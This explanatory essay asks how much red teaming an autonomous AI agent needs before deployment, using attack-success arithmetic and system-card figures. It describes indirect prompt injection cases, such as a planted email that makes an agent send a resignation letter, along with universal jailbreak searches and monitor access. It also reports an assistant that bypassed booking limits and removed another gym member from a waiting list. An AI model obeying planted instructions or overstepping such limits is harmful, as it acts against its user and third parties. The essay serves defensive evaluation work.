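# How much red teaming is enough before deploying an autonomous AI agent

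## What red teaming an agent involves

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had teams carry out mock attacks on classified systems, and AI companies later adopted it from the security industry.

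Testers can always try one more attack, so a developer has to decide when a product has been tested enough to release. There is no agreed rule for that decision. At a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants from universities, government and industry acknowledged that the field had no best practices even for carrying out red teaming. The decision is harder for AI agents because they take actions as well as produce text.

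### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes an agent's usual parts. The language model has written instructions and sometimes a memory that lasts between sessions. The tools connect it to other systems. Controls limit what the agent may see or change, check its behaviour automatically, and require a person's approval at certain points. A log records what the agent did.

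An agent that has been tricked may act before anyone can intervene, for example by sending an email, whereas a tricked chatbot only produces text that a person still has to act on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) frames the tester's question as whether a series of inputs, spread over several turns, tools and sessions, can cause a harmful action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that each step in such a series may look harmless while the steps together do damage. A tester who checks replies one at a time can therefore miss the failure.

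The attacker may also be someone the user has never met, and the attack can succeed even when the user does nothing careless. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates this with an exploit that the company's automated attacker found in tests of its browser agent. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent opens the inbox and finds a stranger's email containing instructions to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. It treats the instructions as legitimate and sends the letter, and it never writes the out-of-office reply.

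In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the agent's own input. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper on a large public attack competition, credits work from 2022 and 2023 with formalising the distinction. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that lead an agent into unintended, harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to an old weakness in computing, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally have to combine the developer's instructions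 with untrusted content, such as a stranger's email, in a single input.

Red teaming can test only a sample of the possible prompt injection attacks, because they can come from so many places. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any webpage, and calls the attack surface effectively unbounded. Users also tend to see only the agent's final response, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* warns that an attack can succeed without leaving any trace there. Testers therefore need to inspect what the agent did as well as what it reported, and a developer cannot count on user complaints to reveal what the testers missed.

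### The target is the whole product

Red teaming an agent means attacking the whole product, including the model and the software around it. Drawing on Microsoft's experience, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks that work on a bare model may fail against the finished product, and that a team that looks only at the model will miss weaknesses in the databases, filters and other software around it. They advise testers to start from the harm, such as stolen data, and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it.

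Testers next map what the agent can actually do. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an account by a law firm that runs such tests, reports that this mapping often shows the agent can do more than the product team intended, because tools that seem safe alone become unsafe in combination. Testers then probe the limits on authority, data and spending, feed the tools malformed or extreme inputs, and try chains of steps in which an early action sets up a later one.

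Many agents ask the user to confirm before they send an email or complete a purchase, but this can be a weak last line of defence. ZwillGen found that approval prompts are more often interface design than a useful security boundary, since an agent can split a consequential act into ordinary-looking steps or describe it too narrowly. Users may also turn the prompts off as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users were still watching the agent, and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Even so, a red team that tests only with every confirmation switched on misses the way many customers use the product.

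Some failures happen without an attacker. ZwillGen describes an Australian gym member who had an AI assistant book classes. The assistant bypassed the limit on how far ahead members can book, then removed another member from a waiting list and moved its user up one place. Microsoft's team covers such cases by acting as ordinary users as well as hostile ones.

### Attacks, attackers and the ways of testing them

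A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The attacker is often the user. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as answering one forbidden question, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class, such as helping with nearly any request related to a cyberattack. A universal jailbreak is much worse for the developer, because anyone who has it can use it across the whole class without further work. The term can mislead because CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also uses "universal" for families of prompt injections that often transferred from one test task or model to another.

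An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the target behaves, which can make it far more successful. In an experiment published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, in simulated office tasks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against that model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for the test. These percentages do not carry over to the much newer models that have since replaced it, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of known attacks.

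In a security penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a defined system within an agreed scope and time. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as broader than a penetration test because it should also question the assumptions behind a design. A system card is the document a developer publishes on a model's or product's testing and safeguards, and it is often the only place where outsiders can learn how much red teaming took place. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the developer largely decides what goes into it, which may include the versions tested, the categories of test and the testers' backgrounds.

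### Three purposes, three meanings of "enough"

Developers red team to find flaws they can fix, to measure how often attacks succeed, and to support a claim that a release is safe. Much of the disagreement about how much testing is enough seems to come from treating these three goals as one.

When the goal is to find flaws, a single success is useful. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers caught OpenAI's GPT-4o voice model unintentionally imitating the user's voice, a flaw that clearly needed fixing even without a measure of how often it happened. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist for a similar reason that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking, because a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, can measure only the harms its makers already had in mind. For finding flaws, testing is enough when another week of it would cost more than the flaws it is likely to find are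 worth, though meeting that standard doesn't show how many flaws remain.

Red teams usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. This figure means little without the number of times each attack was tried. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on its test agent and recorded an average success rate of 57% with one attempt at each. When its staff tried each attack 25 times on the same agent, the average rose to 80%. Success rates also varied widely between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files for ransom.

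*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what testers must specify before they can compare one attack success rate with another. They must define what counts as success, the range of attack goals the sample represents, the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information, and how to combine repeated attempts. On this view, the observed rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and testing is enough when the estimate is precise enough for its intended use. A team looking for flaws will rarely produce such an estimate unless it plans to, because it chooses attacks it expects to succeed, and the number of successes then depends on those choices as much as on the agent.

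Supporting a claim that an agent is safe to release requires the most red teaming. CSET notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, yet people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is more hopeful about what tests can support, provided that there are enough trials to tell a real difference from chance, the test inputs resemble what the system will meet in use, and good performance extends beyond the particular examples in the test. Even then, the tests support a limited claim, such as that failures of a named kind are rarer than some stated rate. Testing is enough for this purpose when it rules out the failure rate that the developer could not accept, which depends on who will use the agent and for what. Testing that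 is enough to find the obvious flaws can easily fall far short of this standard.

### What counts as effort

Developers and testers often describe a red-teaming effort in person-hours. These are worth recording, but at least five other quantities affect how much testers learn in that time.

- Calendar time. Forty testers working for one week and one tester working for forty weeks put in the same hours. The longer schedule leaves room to repair a flaw and attack the repair.
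- The number and skill of the testers. For GPT-4, Ahmad and colleagues write, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities; for the image generator DALL-E 3 it cared more about misinformation and bias. An expert in one of these fields is no substitute for an expert in another.
- Access. Testers may see an early model without safeguards, a partly protected version, or something close to the final product. Each has its use, but only the released product has all its monitoring and enforcement in place, so tests before release always have a slightly different target. Insiders can go further. OpenAI let its automated attacker read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders do not see.
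- Computing power. That same attacker learned by trial and error and rehearsed its attacks in a simulator before committing to one. It found strategies that had appeared neither in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. Person-hours would hardly register this work.
- Coverage, the share of the relevant combinations of entry point, harm and attacker that the testers have tried.

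The total hours spent on red teaming convey little about its quality, most clearly because they don't show what was covered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists five routes of attack: a single direct request, gradual steering over many turns, poisoned tool results, poisoned memory, and messages from another compromised agent. IMDA lists five kinds of harmful outcome, including unauthorised actions and data breaches. With just two sorts of attacker, the user and an outsider, that makes 50 combinations. If all were relevant, a 200-hour campaign would allow four hours for each, with no time for retesting. Another team might spend all 200 hours on poisoned webpages, learning a great deal about those but leaving the other routes untested.

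According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the outcome of red teaming also depends on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Two efforts of equal length can differ in all of these.

### What counts as the size of a deployment

The amount of red teaming must also depend on what the developer is about to release. The number of tasks users give the agent is a better measure than the number of users, since each task could go wrong. Neither number measures how bad a failure would be. To judge that, IMDA considers whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. For example, a user can reschedule a meeting but can't reliably recall an email sent to a customer.

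In IMDA's scheme, an agent's access to outside systems raises both the likelihood of an attack, because untrusted text can get in, and the harm from one, because data can get out. Exposure, meaning how often a deployed agent encounters an attack, therefore depends on the agent's permissions as well as its number of users.

A company can shrink a deployment in this sense without losing users. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software firm, sorted its internal IT requests before deploying an agent to help with them. The agent handles about 60% by itself, mostly password resets and similar jobs that staff can reverse. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Red teamers therefore have far fewer dangerous actions to consider than the volume of requests suggests.

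Averages across many deployments can be falsely reassuring. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. But that 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic cautions that the averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

Suppose two agents have each had 200 hours of red teaming. One summarises internal meeting notes for 50 employees and can't change anything. The other reads and sends email for a million people. If one in a thousand of them receives a hostile email each week, the second agent faces 1,000 attacks a week, and an attack that works once in a thousand tries will succeed about once a week.

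## Setting the failure rate that the tests must rule out

Before red teamers start, the developer has to give them a claim about the deployed agent that their tests could disprove. For example, "Across all users, planted instructions will make the agent leak private data less than once a year" is specific enough if the developer can work out what success rate it allows for a single attack. "The agent resists prompt injection" is too vague, because every agent resists some attacks.

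### From a deployment to a rate

The developer first lists the possible harms by severity. For an agent that reads email and browses the web, a spoiled summary is a nuisance, and an unwanted purchase can usually be refunded. The worst harms are those that nobody can undo. The security firm Gray Swan worked with several developers and government institutes to build a test that concentrates on these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the test's 28 scenarios, in which attackers try to steal private data, destroy data, compromise a system or trigger unintended payments.

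Different kinds of attackers get very different numbers of chances, so each kind needs a separate estimate. One attacker might plant instructions on a webpage and wait for any agent to read them. Another might choose a particular victim and send email after email. A third might be the user, attempting a jailbreak.

For the attacker who plants instructions and waits, the estimate is a multiplication:

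expected compromises = tasks × share of tasks that meet an attack × share of those attacks that succeed

Suppose an agent has 1 million users who each give it 5 tasks a day, for a total of 5 million. If it encounters a planted instruction in 1 task out of 10,000, it encounters 500 a day. If 0.2% of those instructions succeed, which is close to the rate against Sonnet 5 in a public bug bounty, the agent is compromised about once a day. This number rises or falls in proportion to each input.

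| Change to the example | Expected compromises |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 a day |
| Users give the agent 20 tasks a day | 4 a day |
| 1 task in 1,000 meets a planted instruction | 10 a day |
| 1 task in 1 million meets one | 1 every 100 days |
| 1% of attacks succeed | 5 a day |
| 0.02% of attacks succeed | 1 every 10 days |

When Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" for a browser agent. Five compromises a day for a product of this size is one example of that risk.

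A developer can set a target for the tests by dividing the number of compromises it will accept by the number of planted instructions the agent will meet over the same period. If the agent meets 500 a day, accepting one compromise a day means the attack success rate can be no higher than 1 in 500. Accepting only one a year lowers the limit to 1 in 182,500, which would take far more trials to demonstrate.

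The second target may be stricter than necessary, because not every planted instruction is meant to cause the worst harm. If 1 in 100 is meant to steal private data, the agent meets 1,825 such attempts a year, and a success rate of 1 in 1,825 would keep data thefts to about one a year. The developer needs a separate exposure estimate for each harm, and should be wary of a low estimate because attackers can change their aims after release.

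### One page, thousands of agents

The multiplication gives an average of one compromise a day, which suggests that compromises happen at a steady rate. If they were independent, a day with ten or more would come about once in 25,000 years.

But the compromises are not independent, because the agents all run on the same model and many may read the same page. Anthropic points out that a single planted instruction on a public webpage or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose a target. Suppose that all the encounters in the example come from one popular page, which 50,000 agents read on one day in every hundred, so the average is still 500 encounters a day. Suppose also that the 0.2% means that 1 planted instruction in 500 works on nearly every agent and the rest work on none. Most such pages would then compromise no one, but about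 one in 500 would compromise nearly 50,000 users in a day. The two deployments would have the same long-run average but would not be equally safe.

Something similar has already happened through software rather than a webpage. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a component that dozens of agent frameworks rely on, was available for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Red teaming the model would not have prevented this, but the incident illustrates how quickly one failure can spread.

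A developer worried about this needs a limit on the worst day as well as on the yearly total. That limit depends partly on how fast the developer can respond. If the 50,000 visits are spread evenly over the day, blocking the instruction within an hour limits exposure to about 2,000 agents.

### Success per attempt and success per scenario

An attacker who has chosen a victim can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

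1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that one attempt fails is (1 − p), so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Developers therefore report both success per attempt, the share of all attempts that worked, and success per scenario, the share of test tasks in which at least one attempt worked. The Sonnet 5 card, published in June 2026, gives both figures for coding agents, browser agents and computer-use agents, which operate a graphical screen. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error, while the browser tests used attacks by professional red teamers. In these results, "thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts.

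| Sonnet 5 test | Attempts per scenario | Successes without added safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, thinking | 200 | 0.31% of attempts; 7 of 40 scenarios | 0.09%; 5 of 40 |
| Coding, no thinking | 200 | 0.29%; 6 of 40 | 0.13%; 5 of 40 |
| Computer use, thinking | 200 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 1.46%; 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, no thinking | 200 | 6.04%; 7 of 14 | 3.82%; 7 of 14 |
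| Browser, thinking | 10 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Browser, no thinking | 10 | 1.01%; 7 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In the coding test with thinking and no added safeguards, 0.31% of 8,000 attempts is about 25 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the formula predicts at least one success in 46% of scenarios, or 18 or 19 of the 40. The attacker succeeded in only seven, where about 1.8% of attempts worked. Some of this bunching may occur because the attacker is a tool that can reuse an attack that works. The computer-use results were even more uneven. With equal odds, the attacker would have been expected to succeed in nearly all 14 scenarios, but it succeeded in four.

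Older results follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt in every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of success, the figure would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. A few scenarios evidently took many more attempts to break than the average suggested.

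This matters for the exposure calculation because the 0.31% depends on the mix of scenarios in the test. Suppose the seven weak coding scenarios represent one type of task and the agent is safe on everything else. If that type makes up half of what users ask for, attacks succeed about 0.9% of the time in use, and 500 encounters a day produce four or five compromises. If it makes up 1% of use, the same number of encounters produces one compromise every 11 days. A developer who knows where the weakness lies can also restrict the agent on those tasks, which may help more than lowering the average success rate.

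Safeguards can lower the attacker's success rate per attempt without reducing the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeds. In the computer-use test with thinking, they removed about a third of the successful attempts, yet the attacker still succeeded in four scenarios. That gives some protection against a malicious page that each agent reads once, but much less against someone who can try 200 times. Small changes in the scenario count mean little, though. With safeguards, the count for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, rose from 8 to 11 of the 40 coding scenarios, even though the attacker's success rate per attempt fell slightly.

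Scenario counts also can't be compared between tests that allow different numbers of attempts. The browser attackers had 10 tries at each scenario, compared with 200 in the other tests, so they had less chance to find a rare weakness. If every attempt had the same 0.93% chance of success, we would expect attackers to succeed at least once in 11 or 12 of the 129 scenarios, not far from the nine observed.

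The exposure calculation should use the failure rate of the product as users will get it. In the browser test, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, also had no failures in the 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's broader test, however, attackers still had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Even with no failures in a test, the true failure rate may be slightly above zero, and a small rate matters at 182,500 encounters a year.

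Test figures like these may be too high or too low for real use. Anthropic calls its test attacker deliberately permissive because it can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But Shade prepared its coding attacks against earlier models before Anthropic ran them against Sonnet 5. An attacker who practised on Sonnet 5 itself might do better, as CAISI's testers did when they tailored their attacks to one model.

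### Which inputs anyone knows

A developer can estimate the number of tasks from a trial or a similar product before release, then count them once the product is in use. It can measure success rates in tests, with the difficulties just described. The weakest input is exposure, the share of tasks in which the agent encounters a planted instruction. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published this figure for its deployed agents.

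The best public evidence is instead a count of webpages that contain planted instructions. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about 1 in 124,000. An agent that read ten randomly chosen pages per task would encounter such a page in about 1 in 12,400 tasks. That is close to the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example, but mostly by coincidence.

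Agents don't choose pages at random, but the crawl counts each page once, however many visitors it has. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of these instructions among the 10,000 most popular sites. Most of the instructions also weren't attempts at theft. Site operators had planted 81% of them on their own pages, and many were meant to protect content or detect bots. Both points suggest that agents encounter harmful instructions in fewer than 1 in 12,400 tasks.

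The count may also be too low, because the search could miss instructions in other languages or in disguised wording, and the crawl under-represents pages behind a login. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a commentary on the study, stresses that the study presents its count as a lower bound. An email agent mostly reads private content that no such crawl reaches.

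Google ran a similar search and also found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few instructions aimed at stealing or destroying data were crude. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, so an exposure estimate made before release could soon be out of date.

Live traffic gives a much higher figure. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* says that detections of long malicious inputs, which are more typical of attacks through content, rose about fivefold from March to May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and its figure counts prompts rather than tasks. Still, if 1% of tasks in the worked example met an attack, the agent would be compromised 100 times a day instead of once.

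The planted instructions on the web today may also be weaker than the attacks in a red team's tests. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models that were summarising webpages. Commercial closed models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%, and small open models did so in 4.2% of trials. The models had no tools to misuse, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a full agent would take a harmful action.

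Developers can improve on these estimates. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that enters the model through its browser extension and flags possible prompt injections. A count of those flags, corrected for misses and false alarms, would directly estimate exposure. A small trial before the full release could do the same, though the estimate might be too low because attackers have little reason to target a product that few people use. If the product then gains ten times as many users and attracts ten times as many attacks per task, expected compromises rise a hundredfold.

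Until such data exist, a single exposure figure gives false precision. A developer could instead consider a range, say from 1 task in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and check whether the agent would be acceptable at the highest exposure. If not, measuring exposure further may be as useful as more red teaming.

### When a single success matters

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objects to this approach. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the few that still work and needs only one to steal the data. He is largely right about a persistent attacker who targets a specific victim. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. His argument is weaker for a planted page that each agent reads once, because a filter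 that stops 99% of attacks then protects 99% of the potential victims.

His argument is strongest for catastrophic harms, such as an agent helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can compensate people for a few hundred unwanted purchases a year and fix the flaw, but it can't do that after a mass-casualty attack, so averaging the two harms makes no sense.

The calculation also changes because the attacker here is the user, who looks for a weakness instead of waiting for an agent to come across a planted page. It no longer includes the share of ordinary tasks that meet an attack, and depends instead on the total number of attempts by all attackers. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, 100 people making 1,000 attempts each have a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If that success is a universal jailbreak, the others can use it too.

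For these harms, Anthropic first assesses what the model could do, then how often an attack would work. One threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 meets this threshold, so it applied the protections for models that do, including real-time filters and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It judged the remaining risk "low but still not negligible".

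A developer may therefore need two kinds of claim. For harms it can repair, the claim is a rate, such as fewer than one unwanted purchase a week at 500 encounters a day. For catastrophic harms, the claim is that attackers with a stated level of skill, access and time will not find a universal jailbreak. The exposure calculation can't determine how many hours of attack the second claim should cover.

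## What laboratories report having spent

A developer deciding how many hours to spend on red teaming could start from what others have spent. OpenAI's system cards are useful for this because they cover a series of agents since July 2025, and some of the same outside groups tested more than one of them. The cards include some large figures, but the units vary from card to card, and the best-documented effort went into biological and cyber misuse. For prompt injection, the cards include test results but no person-hours.

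### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that could browse the web, run code in a terminal and read files in a user's connected accounts. OpenAI had people red team it for prompt injection and for help with biological weapons, and the card describes the biological testing in much more detail. OpenAI had decided to treat the agent as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for risks of severe harm, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create a severe biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and called the decision a precaution.

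Most of the attacks on the biological safeguards came from three groups.

- Sixteen members of OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety, attacked a pre-release version of the product. They made 179 submissions. They believed 110 of these were unsafe and flagged the other 69 as probably safe but worth a second look, including 25 where the agent had refused a harmless request. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but doesn't give the split.
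- FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, which got past some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, a potential single point of failure. Even so, it found the agent more resilient than other models it had tested in a comparable way.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. It began with an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of the agent. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which real attackers can't. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing.

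FAR.AI is the only one of the three with a figure for hours. The card also gives hours for work that measured what the agent could do if it cooperated. Two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent about 10 hours with the agent, and seven other experts spent three to five hours each. Including FAR.AI's time, the total is 71 to 85 hours of expert work, but only FAR.AI's 40 hours tested the safeguards.

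OpenAI also gave one-hour quizzes to people with no background in biology to see whether the agent would help a novice. Participants took 81 of these quizzes with the agent available. Counting them would roughly double the total, but the participants were not trying to find jailbreaks.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns against the company's biological safeguards. That is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and 125 times FAR.AI's figure. OpenAI refers readers to the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for more information, but the agent card doesn't contain the number. The post also doesn't break down the hours by campaign or by product.

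OpenAI writes that several organisations specialising in cybersecurity and an internal team tested for prompt injection, concentrating on data theft. It does not name the organisations or give the number of testers, their hours or how many of their attacks worked. It says it left out specific attacks and fixes to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap, which is a good reason to withhold those details but a much weaker reason to withhold the testers' hours.

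The card includes automated test results for the model without its other safeguards. In scenarios drawn from the red teaming, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on webpages 95% of the time, but it resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch sensitive data before leaking it. The full product had further defences, including filters, confirmation prompts and terminal restrictions, but OpenAI doesn't report how often attacks succeeded against all of them together.

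The testing before release missed at least one serious attack. CAISI, which had received early access, later red teamed the released product and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI reports that the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and they needed expertise in both conventional security and AI agents to see how an attacker could use them.

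Any red teaming effort will miss something, so one missed attack doesn't prove that the earlier effort was too small. But unless laboratories report their hours, outsiders can't tell whether skilled attackers missed these flaws for 50 hours or 5,000, and so can't learn much about how many hours the next agent needs.

### Why OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

The agent card has a short passage on whether the measures against biological misuse were sufficient. It begins from a threat model in which an attacker has to question the agent persistently, over weeks or months, to cause severe harm. A jailbreak that works once is therefore not much use, so OpenAI concentrated on preventing universal ones. It acknowledges that someone may still discover a universal jailbreak after release, and gives three main reasons for accepting that risk:

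1. Universal jailbreaks will be hard to find.
2. OpenAI may ban users who try to get dangerous biological content, and in extreme cases report them to the police.
3. OpenAI expects to find out about publicly discovered jailbreaks, through its bug bounty and other monitoring, and to fix them quickly.

None of these reasons refers to an amount of testing. Red teaming could support the first reason directly if testers recorded how long each universal jailbreak took, but the card gives only the number found. OpenAI writes in the later post that by the end of the rapid testing with UK AISI, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This is better evidence than a total of hours because it describes how the difficulty changed as the safeguards improved. The testers also had inside information, and OpenAI had switched off the system that would have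 banned them.

OpenAI did test the second reason, by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. Staff reviewed and banned the accounts of every red teamer active in that period. Real attackers may be harder to catch, since they have more reason to hide what they want or spread their questions across several accounts. OpenAI has measures against people who return under new accounts, but the card doesn't report any test of those measures.

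The third reason applies to jailbreaks that become public. If an attacker keeps one private, OpenAI won't know to fix it unless its monitoring of ordinary traffic detects the misuse.

The argument relies heavily on what happens after release, which is reasonable for a harm that takes months to carry out. If OpenAI can notice and block an attacker within days, it doesn't need to find every jailbreak beforehand. The argument is much weaker for prompt injection, because an agent can send away a user's private data in a single session, long before anyone reviews a flag.

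The card has no equivalent passage for prompt injection, the risk most specific to agents. It lists the defences and the test results but not the effort spent, and OpenAI never argues that the remaining risk is low enough to release the product. The Preparedness Framework partly explains the missing argument, because it covers only severe harm, and the theft of a user's email doesn't qualify.

Even for biological misuse, the passage is a judgement made at the end of testing. It includes no criterion for how much testing is enough and doesn't specify a result that would have stopped the release. The novice study came closest to having such a criterion. OpenAI decided beforehand how large an improvement in quiz scores it needed to be able to detect, then found no improvement of that size.

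### How the figures get garbled

ChatGPT agent's red teaming included three separate efforts. Sixteen people with PhDs relevant to biosafety tested it, FAR.AI had 40 hours with it, and UK AISI found seven universal exploits. VentureBeat's introduction combined these into one team of 16 security researchers with PhDs who had 40 hours and found all seven exploits, though the article later attributes the hours and the exploits correctly.

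The opening version is badly misleading as a benchmark. It could mean that each of the 16 researchers had 40 hours, for a total of 640, or that they shared 40 hours, for two and a half hours each, but neither reading matches what OpenAI did.

The article also says the 110 submissions ranged from prompt injections to attempts to extract biological information, although all of them came from the biological campaign. It reports that OpenAI resolved 16 critical vulnerabilities, but some of those 16 submissions may have contained only material that OpenAI's policy allowed.

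VentureBeat wrongly lists three scores as security improvements after the red team's discoveries, such as a rise from 82% to 95% in ignoring irrelevant instructions. The lower numbers are scores for Operator, OpenAI's previous browser agent, running on an older model, not for ChatGPT agent before the red teaming. The card also has scores for a newer version of Operator, which VentureBeat left out.

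| Attacks resisted | Operator, older model | Operator, newer model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on webpages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Fetching data and then leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than the newer Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse on both tests of data theft. The table does not show the effect of red teaming.

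### From person-hours to GPU-hours

A year later, OpenAI reported part of its effort as computing time. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms a widely quoted figure of more than 700,000 GPU-hours spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Each GPU-hour is an hour's work by the equivalent of an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, so the total is roughly a month's work for 1,000 A100s.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the normal model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate for this one attack was 10.0% at first and fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them.

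Human testers at four private red-teaming organisations had access to the same safeguards from June 3, 2026, just over a month before the July 9 release, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch. UK AISI also tested the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak it received, but UK AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones.

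A large amount of testing doesn't by itself show that an agent is ready to deploy. OpenAI called the testing more intensive than for any earlier release, yet a small expert team could still break the safeguards in about an afternoon. The team had unusual access, including to the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and live feedback on what the filters had flagged. An attacker without this access would probably need longer, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

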